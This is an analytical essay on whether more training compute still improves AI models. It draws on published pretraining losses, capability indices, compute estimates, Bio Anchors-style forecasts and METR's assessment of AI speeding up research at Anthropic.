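OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length before answering, so its improvement came mostly from pretraining. Many people found the improvement small and concluded that bigger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. In March 2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, described models from Meta and xAI as failures of the same kind.

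How bad GPT-4.5 looks depends on what one compares it with. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared pretraining losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The numbers for OpenAI's models appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet:

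| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so the bigger pretraining run produced a better model. But o1, which was already available, scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 soon scored 22 points higher. Both started from pretrained models that predicted text about as well as GPT-4o's, so RL and longer reasoning had added more than the extra pretraining did.

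*My AGI timeline updates from GPT 5 and 2025 so far* suggests that OpenAI expected less from additional pretraining than from additional RL, since the company probably did not build GPT-5 on a much better pretrained model. That choice is evidence about which was the better investment in 2025, when RL was still cheap to scale up, but it is weak evidence of whether pretraining had reached a limit.

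GPT-4.5 was also a smaller step in compute than the roughly 100-fold steps between earlier GPT generations. Outside estimates put the largest runs of 2024 at about 3e26 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 was one of them, it used about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4, or roughly three fifths of a generation on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure, and the result looks much worse if the run was larger. Mertens and colleagues assumed 4e27 FLOP, which would make it a 200-fold step.

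OpenAI may also have had trouble carrying out its large runs. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the spring of 2026. Anyone can blame poor execution for a disappointing run, so this explanation deserves weight only if the company later fixes the problem and the gains return. The gains did return at OpenAI, where GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.115 lower than GPT-4.5's, about four times the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o.

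The cases of Meta and xAI are harder to judge because the companies' models differ in more than compute. GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute, which shows that a company can buy a great deal of compute and use it less well than a rival. Showing that more compute had stopped helping would require comparing xAI's large model with a smaller one that xAI had built in the same way. Marcus's examples are therefore a better argument against betting on the company with the most chips than against expecting the field's best model to keep improving.

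### Which abilities came at which loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. For 13 models since GPT-3.5, OpenAI measured the average error on a fixed sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of training. He connects the losses to abilities that appeared along the way:

| Approximate loss | Model | What the model could do |
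|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Make productive use of written reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | A recent model that OpenAI tested on open mathematical problems | Produce groundbreaking results |

Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities, and RL, prompting and other techniques draw them out. On this view, the jump from GPT-4o to o1 doesn't count against loss as a measure of capability. A model with a loss of about 0.91 could already reason usefully in writing, which led OpenAI to develop the ability further with RL. He admits that written reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering the loss, so loss doesn't fully measure progress.

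The list of abilities was compiled afterwards, and Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these losses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, questions whether the lower loss caused the advance in mathematics. Much else at OpenAI improved over the same years, so almost any measure of progress would have reached a new level around the time of the mathematical results. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues are better evidence that loss matters in itself, but those models had at most a billion parameters.

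A rough check of the losses also suggests that GPT-4.5 underperformed even as a pretraining run, leaving RL aside. Its loss was about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. An unreleased OpenAI model has since reached 0.732, so the floor on this sample of code must be lower than that. GPT-4.5 therefore removed at most 19 percent of the distance between GPT-4's loss and the floor. Under the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to web text, 15 times the compute should remove about 33 percent of that distance.

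But a small difference in how the models divide text could explain most of that shortfall. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older one than GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the change. If a tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict on average, so the average loss per token rises. If the newer tokenizer needed 3 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss would be about 0.94 measured in the newer tokens, and GPT-4.5 would have removed up to 30 percent of the remaining distance, close to what the formula predicts.

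### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster in 2026 than before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the speed-up is about 4-fold to 10-fold. At the slower rate, OpenAI would have needed more than six years to get from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

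The slower line averages over a very uneven history. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. As Mowshowitz points out, it then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, except with GPT-4.5. METR's factor of seven therefore partly reflects how little the loss fell in the middle years. Over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by almost 0.06 a year on average. The recent rate is still a large acceleration, at nearly three times that average.

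gw would expect delayed work arriving all at once to produce a long stall followed by a rapid recovery. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to where METR's lines meet. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. By gw's count, five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for several overlapping increases in scale. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

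OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to AI systems automating the work. It adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. Neither OpenAI nor gw separates the effect of research from that of compute, though this is what a forecaster relying on compute most needs to know.

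The cause also affects how long the loss can keep falling this fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. From the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach that range in two and a half to four months at the recent rate, or in about one and a half to two and a half years at the earlier one. If OpenAI has been using up a stock of delayed research, the loss should soon start to fall more slowly, unless AI systems produce new ideas quickly enough to replace that stock. Pachocki thinks they might, and says AI could bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics.

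### Whether the acceleration is a measurement artefact

According to Mowshowitz, Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company measured the losses. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. OpenAI acknowledges that it held out little text for the test. A small sample of one company's code may be unusual in ways that favour some models over others.

The change of tokenizer probably doesn't explain the break in 2026, because it came with GPT-4o in 2024. It would mainly have made the years just before the break look flatter than they were. Changes in the training data could matter more. If OpenAI's newer models trained on more code that resembles its own, they would predict the sample better without improving as much at other things. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists other ways to change the measured loss without affecting how good the model is after RL.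 A developer can lower the learning rate differently at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data diverge from that of the training data. He raises them because companies could use them to get around a limit on loss, but a company could also make such a change for ordinary reasons and accidentally change the shape of its loss curve.

Microsoft's result makes it less likely that the whole fall in loss is an artefact. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same sample with the same tokenizer. It reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and far below GPT-4.5's. A change in OpenAI's training practices can't explain Microsoft's low loss unless Microsoft made the same change. But a single Microsoft model can't show when the loss started to fall faster.

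Anthropic's record covers more time. Kaplan published it in December 2026 in reply to Pachocki, who had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss so that AI doesn't advance faster than they can understand and monitor it. Anthropic measures loss on different text and in different units, so its numbers are not on the same scale as OpenAI's, though one can compare the shapes of the curves. The losses and scores below for Claude models come from 机器之心. It dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic announced the model on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the table gives November:

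| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
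| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026, but the steepening depends mostly on the unreleased models. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, or about 0.031 if 机器之心's September date is right. If the second period ends instead with the unreleased model of November 2026, the rate is about 0.043 a year, or twice the earlier rate. This comparison probably exaggerates the acceleration, because a released model usually exists inside the company for some time before its release date. Cotra and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving OpenAI's unreleased model out of their fit.

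Anthropic's released models show no break like OpenAI's. This fits the idea that OpenAI was recovering from a stall of its own, and counts against explanations that should have affected the whole industry at once, such as a sudden leap in AI's ability to do research. But it also fits Ord's suspicion that the break is an artefact of OpenAI's measurements, since such an artefact would not appear in Anthropic's. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same models' losses on several other kinds of text, measured per byte so that the choice of tokenizer makes no difference.

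### Loss and capability on different schedules

Kaplan's main objection to limits on loss is that they would miss the effect of large-scale RL. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper one. A model that predicts text well will have at least a certain level of ability, and RL can raise it far above that level.

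Progress on the two measures also sped up at different times, which shows how loosely they are connected. The best score on the public ECI began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and Epoch AI notes that growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40 percent that October. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell several times faster than before, but METR found no acceleration of similar size in the ECI, according to 机器之心.

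The AECI scores also give a rough idea of how much capability rises as loss falls. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which reasons at length, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose by 27.4 points, or 5.4 points for each 0.028. OpenAI also improved its RL in that period, so pretraining probably contributed even less than 5.4 points for each 0.028. By contrast, Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as the loss approaches its unknown floor.

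The AECI comparison doesn't refute him. It relies on one early pair of models, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations but its own in their best internal ones. An index built from benchmarks may also underweight solving problems that no person had solved. But for now, forecasters can't predict how fast capability will rise from how fast the loss is falling.

The most encouraging evidence for the compute bet in these records is the order in which the gains came. Pretraining hardly improved at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but RL and long reasoning made its products far more capable. Pretraining then started to improve again, a few months after Ord had predicted that RL would soon stop being cheap to scale up. At the end of 2025, a forecast that extended the trend in ECI scores would have been about right, even though the loss alone suggested that progress had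 almost stopped. This is the pattern we would expect if new methods take over when old ones fade, except that pretraining had not faded for good. The records still don't show how much of the progress required more compute.

### Better models without larger runs

Anthropic's disclosure about compute is the most surprising evidence on that question. On the day Kaplan's post appeared, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that had advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and often much less. McCandlish later clarified that the total includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another LessWrong post.

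A model trained with less than 1e26 FLOP used under a third of the compute that outsiders estimate for the largest runs of 2024, and under a fifth of Grok 4's. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year from 3e26 FLOP in 2024, they would have reached 7.5e27 by 2026, at least 75 times the compute of most of these Claude models. Capability still rose a great deal, which people who equate "more compute" with bigger individual training runs would not have predicted.

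The disclosure is also evidence of how fast methods and data have improved. Ho estimated that they raise efficiency between twofold and fiftyfold a year, with tenfold as his best guess. At twofold a year, 1e26 FLOP in 2026 would achieve only what 4e26 FLOP did in 2024, hardly more than the largest runs of that year used. At tenfold, it would achieve what 1e28 FLOP did in 2024. The new Claude models are so much better than those of 2024 that the low end of Ho's range now looks unlikely, at least for Anthropic. Kaplan also thinks that better methods have become the main source of growth in capability, and that pretraining loss is therefore a much better indicator of a model's ability than the total compute of its training run.

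McCandlish's disclosure covers only "most" models, though. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that this could exclude Mythos and Fable, the strongest models, and probably Opus 5.5. He thinks the disclosure more likely applies to some of the earlier Opus models. If Fable 5 took 3e26 FLOP, as he supposes, and Anthropic's newest methods make compute about three times as effective, training another model as good as Fable 5 would still take about 1e26 FLOP. He guesses that the model Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027 will take about 1.5e27 FLOP.

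If Nesov is right, Anthropic's best models are still its largest, and more compute still produces more capable models within the company. But his guess for Fable 5 is no higher than outside estimates for the largest runs of 2024. Even if his numbers are right, AI progressed rapidly for about two years without a clear increase in the size of single runs.

A training run's total can also leave out compute that contributed to the model, as it usually does with distillation. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have gained some of its ability from Mythos through distillation. The total also excludes compute used for experiments. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it.

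Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and roughly two thirds of that didn't go to serving customers. If a chip performs 4e14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending would pay for more than 40 such runs. Even if the assumed price is wrong by a factor of two, most of the compute must have gone to something other than a few final training runs.

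The claim that more compute produces more capable AI can therefore still be true despite the disclosure, if compute means everything a company uses to develop its models. That version is much harder to test, because forecasters can estimate the compute for a single run from a model's size and training data, but they have no public series that matches each company's total research compute with the capability of its models. Kaplan thinks that, as AI makes research more productive, a company might stay at the frontier without ever training a model on more than 1e26 FLOP. Anyone who tracked only the largest runs would then see capability rise with no growth in compute.

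Anthropic had a reason to publicise the figure. California and New York use 1e26 FLOP as a threshold in their AI safety laws, and since June 2026 Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower such thresholds to 1e25. The disclosure supports that request, because powerful models could fall outside the rules under the current thresholds. This interest may explain why McCandlish made such a broad statement instead of giving a figure for each model. Separate figures would have been far more useful for judging what compute contributes.

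Google has given compute more of the credit. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but that Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend. It attributed this to more compute and greater organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Unlike outside analysts, Google can check this explanation against its own records. But compute and organisational investment increased together, so the explanation doesn't show how much the compute would have achieved alone. To find out, Google would have to train a model with Argon's methods on the compute budget of Argon's predecessor, and compare it with both models.

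## Forecasts built on compute, and how long compute can keep growing

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now at METR, used compute to estimate when somebody could train a human-level AI system. Her report is usually called Bio Anchors because she based her estimates of the necessary compute on biology. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which most forecasters now consider much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander traced most of the error to one of the report's inputs.

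### From a requirement to a date

The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the compute needed to train a human-level system.
2. Project how much compute a developer will be able to afford for one training run, given its budget and the price of chips.
3. Project the efficiency gain from better methods and multiply it by the affordable compute. Forecasters call the product *effective compute*, meaning the amount of compute that would give the same result with the methods of the starting year.
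4. Find the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement.

Nobody could measure the requirement, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses. The central ones start from the computation in a human brain. They also depend on how long a model has to work before anyone can tell whether it did well, because longer tasks take more compute per training example. Cotra considered lengths from seconds to years. Her most extreme guess was the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution. For this she counted only nematodes, which are tiny worms, because other animals added so little to the total.

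GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took on the order of 1e23 FLOP to train. If a human-level system needs 1e35 FLOP, effective compute would have to grow a trillionfold from there. That would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, the rate Cotra expected, and fewer than 12 years at 10.7-fold. Making the requirement ten times larger adds less than two years in either case, so an error in the growth rate can easily change the forecast more than an error in the requirement.

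Alexander concludes that the choice of biological guess hardly mattered. The most plausible one, a brain-sized model trained on tasks of hours to days, gives almost the same date as Cotra's average. But the dates are close partly because her high and low guesses cancelled out. A day has 86,400 seconds, so someone who was sure that training needed day-long tasks would have put the compute requirement almost 100,000 times higher than someone who was sure seconds were enough. At the growth rate Cotra expected, their forecasts would be about nine years apart.

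Cold Takes, a blog that summarised the report, concluded more broadly that within a century, available compute would go from too little to run a brain-sized model to more than training might need, even by quite conservative estimates. This conclusion depends on fewer estimates than the report's.

### Whether a requirement exists at all

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that forecasters can't infer from the brain how much compute AI needs, because the amount depends on the method. A task that is hopeless with one method may be feasible with another, so there is no fixed amount of compute for a trend to reach. Alexander compares this to flight, since nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could in 1920, and a steady gain in efficiency doesn't describe that change well. Alexander's earlier review, archived as *Bio Anchors*, explains that Cotra's model allowed for normal progress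 in algorithms but not for an unpredictable change of method. Yudkowsky thought such changes were more realistic and expected them to bring human-level AI sooner than Cotra predicted.

Cotra assumed that the compute requirement falls every year as efficiency improves. She and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether it falls steadily enough to forecast. She assumed a rate of about 1.3-fold a year, which reduces the compute needed for a given result 14-fold in a decade. The actual rate has been closer to threefold a year, which would reduce it 59,000-fold over the same period. A requirement that changes this much means little without a date, so Yudkowsky was right to distrust it.

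Yudkowsky's prediction of an abrupt change has done less well so far. Alexander sees only two clear breaks in the trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of tasks that models can complete began to grow faster in 2024 because of long reasoning. Alexander does not think the second was the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind. But Yudkowsky also made an argument that did not depend on a new method. If deep learning was not going to succeed until the 2050s, people would probably find something better before then, and if it succeeded sooner, the date would be earlier anyway. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding early, which makes Yudkowsky right that the forecast date was too late. None of this rules out the method Byrnes expects, which would need much less compute.

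### The input that was wrong

In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs with Epoch AI's data. He examined Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, but most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's. The table uses the yearly rates that Alexander reports. The expected growth in compute is the total expected growth divided by the expected efficiency gain.

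| Yearly growth | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency gain | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Her projection of compute was too low largely because she did not factor in longer training runs. On a logarithmic scale, the efficiency gain accounts for about three quarters of the total error.

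Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a well-defined benchmark but not for a human-level system that nobody has built. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, however, and later research found that measured efficiency gains can differ by a factor of ten between tasks and are larger on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains.

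When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging because it agrees with what people now expect. But agreement between forecasts is weak support, since AGI has not happened yet. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that estimating the compute AGI requires was the hard part. It cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised the model but replaced the biological estimates with his own.

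The model was also too confident, giving less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that Cotra used single values for inputs such as efficiency where she should have used ranges. Ho's range for efficiency gains, for example, runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the twelve steps in the example would take 14 years at the low end of that range and about 5 at the high end.

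### When compute itself slows

AI capability can improve more slowly because compute grows more slowly, even if each tenfold increase in compute still brings as much improvement as before. Vladimir Nesov's 2025 estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* show how this might happen. He starts from the chips in the largest training systems and assumes they run at 40 percent of their peak speed for three and a half months.

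| Year | Training system | Compute for one run | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 2e25 FLOP | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 3e26 FLOP | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 4e27 FLOP | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projected | 5e28 FLOP | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projected | | $770 billion |

The speed of these systems grows about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from higher spending, since the cost of a system rises 2.35-fold a year while the amount of computation a dollar buys rises only about 1.4-fold. Nesov considers the 2028 system barely plausible and the 2030 one out of reach unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then. If spending stops growing, speed will grow only about 1.4-fold a year as chips improve.

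Readers of the essay questioned that last figure. One calculated growth from the supply side, multiplying improvements in chips by the number of chips produced and the share that goes into one training run. This estimate matches Nesov's rate for the next few years but then gives growth of about 1.56-fold a year, because factories would keep expanding. Another pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins could shrink, making systems cheaper. Nesov answered that this could happen only once. Even if 60 percent of a system's cost were avoidable margin, removing it would shorten the 22 years he expects the next 2,000-fold increase to take by less than three years.

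Training runs also can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as a practical maximum and finds that the computing power used for the largest runs grows about 2.4-fold a year. Once runs reach their maximum length, training compute can't grow faster than that unless developers add chips more quickly.

| Growth in compute | Years for a tenfold increase | Years for a thousandfold increase |
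|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year (Epoch AI's trend since 2020) | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 12-fold every two years (Nesov's trend) | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 2.4-fold a year (runs no longer get longer) | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| 1.56-fold a year (factories keep expanding) | 5.2 | 15.5 |
| 1.4-fold a year (only price improves) | 6.8 | 20.5 |

If each tenfold increase in compute added the same amount of capability, an improvement that now takes less than two years would take almost seven years at the growth rate on the last line. A forecaster who saw only the capability scores might conclude that scaling had stopped working.

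A slowdown in compute would probably affect AI progress only after a delay. One reader of Nesov's essay estimated that if compute slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn to use the systems they already have. The same reader guessed, with low confidence, that if new compute and hiring stopped completely, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Anyone using a slowdown to test how capability depends on compute would have to wait for this delay to pass.

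Nesov's figures estimate how much compute a system could put into training one model, but developers may not have used that much. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos, quotes Greenblatt's guess that the model took around 1e27 FLOP, a quarter of Nesov's figure for 2026. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP.

### Power, chips and money to 2030

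The slowdown had not begun by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and internally forecasts a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, slightly slower than the threefold growth of 2023 to 2025. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 or 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so Epoch AI expects the companies' computing capacity to grow about fourfold that year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the leading company would have about 10 gigawatts by December 2027, which OpenAI's plans would match or exceed.

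The largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt, enough power for roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI projected that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. Reaching 16 gigawatts from one gigawatt in 2026 would require power to double every year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so satellite images taken in late 2026 can show little of the capacity that developers will have in 2030.

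Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing at their present pace until the end of the decade. It says several things could break the trend, including a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power. A change in how AI is made, such as extensive automation of research, could also break the trend by speeding growth up.

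Money looks like the tightest of these limits. If OpenAI tripled its compute spending every year from the $50 billion planned for 2026, it would spend $450 billion in 2028 and about $4 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of current US annual GDP. The company's spending will therefore have to grow more slowly before then, unless AI transforms the economy first. Training runs could keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of the compute. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, so giving them that whole budget would allow only one more tenfold increase. At fivefold growth a year, that would delay the slowdown by 17 months and leave no compute for experiments.

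### When AI speeds up the research

Some forecasters now expect AI systems doing AI research to cause the next large change in the pace of progress. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data, including training compute and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

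Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Since October 2025, scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the spring, Benjamin Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos's jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute could still have supported the earlier pace of progress by growing at its usual rate, while something else caused the acceleration.

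Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the present acceleration to AI but considers the figure very uncertain. AI mostly assists the company's researchers and does not yet replace them. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight because people put little effort into them, and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

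METR acknowledges weaknesses in the twofold estimate. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal. The result also depends on unreleased models. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because that evidence could help competitors, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

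Few people had expected so large an effect this early. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would at some point before 2029 grow three times as fast as before. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 percent. METR's estimate for Anthropic is still below a threefold speedup, but its range includes one.

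### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance before 2029.

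They infer from METR's numbers that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Counting 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. They then estimated the date in several ways:

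| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
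| Keep only the runs of their full model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The forecast dates agree more closely than the evidence warrants, because most of the methods use Anthropic's own figures or METR's interpretation of them. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates will be too early. When Lifland and colleagues also required their model to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, its date moved later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who shares their concern, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent.

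Although their dates differ from those of Bio Anchors, these forecasts keep part of its method. The model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still needs an estimate of the effective compute at which AI can replace a company's programmers. The forecasters originally based this estimate on METR's measurements of task length, but now prefer to use how much AI speeds programmers up. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the uplift above normal speed is 0.5. Doubling the uplift makes them twice as fast as normal, and doubling it again makes them three times as fast. The forecasters measure how quickly the uplift doubles and extend the trend until AI could do the work alone. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection by replacing guesses about brains with data about existing systems, but the trend still has to hold through stages that nobody has observed.

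### What faster research does to the compute bet

METR's finding counts against forecasting AI progress from growth in training compute alone. Such a forecast would have predicted about half the improvement METR measured at Anthropic from October 2025 onwards. The finding is more favorable to the compute bet itself, because AI systems that speed up research make it more likely that new methods will arrive in time.

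They could also make up for slower growth in compute. The rates measured in the Bio Anchors comparison, 3.6-fold a year for compute and threefold for efficiency, give a rough idea of how much faster efficiency would have to improve. The last column compares rates of progress on a logarithmic scale, so a ninefold yearly efficiency gain counts as twice as fast as a threefold one.

| Case | Compute growth per year | Efficiency gain per year | Pace compared with the early 2020s |
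|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 100% |
| Compute slows | 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 60% |
| Compute slows and research slows with it | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold | 37% |
| Compute slows but AI doubles the pace of research | 1.4-fold | 9-fold | 106% |

Doubling the pace of efficiency gains would therefore fully offset the slowdown Nesov describes. But the last case is optimistic, because efficiency gains depend on compute, whether people or AI systems do the research.

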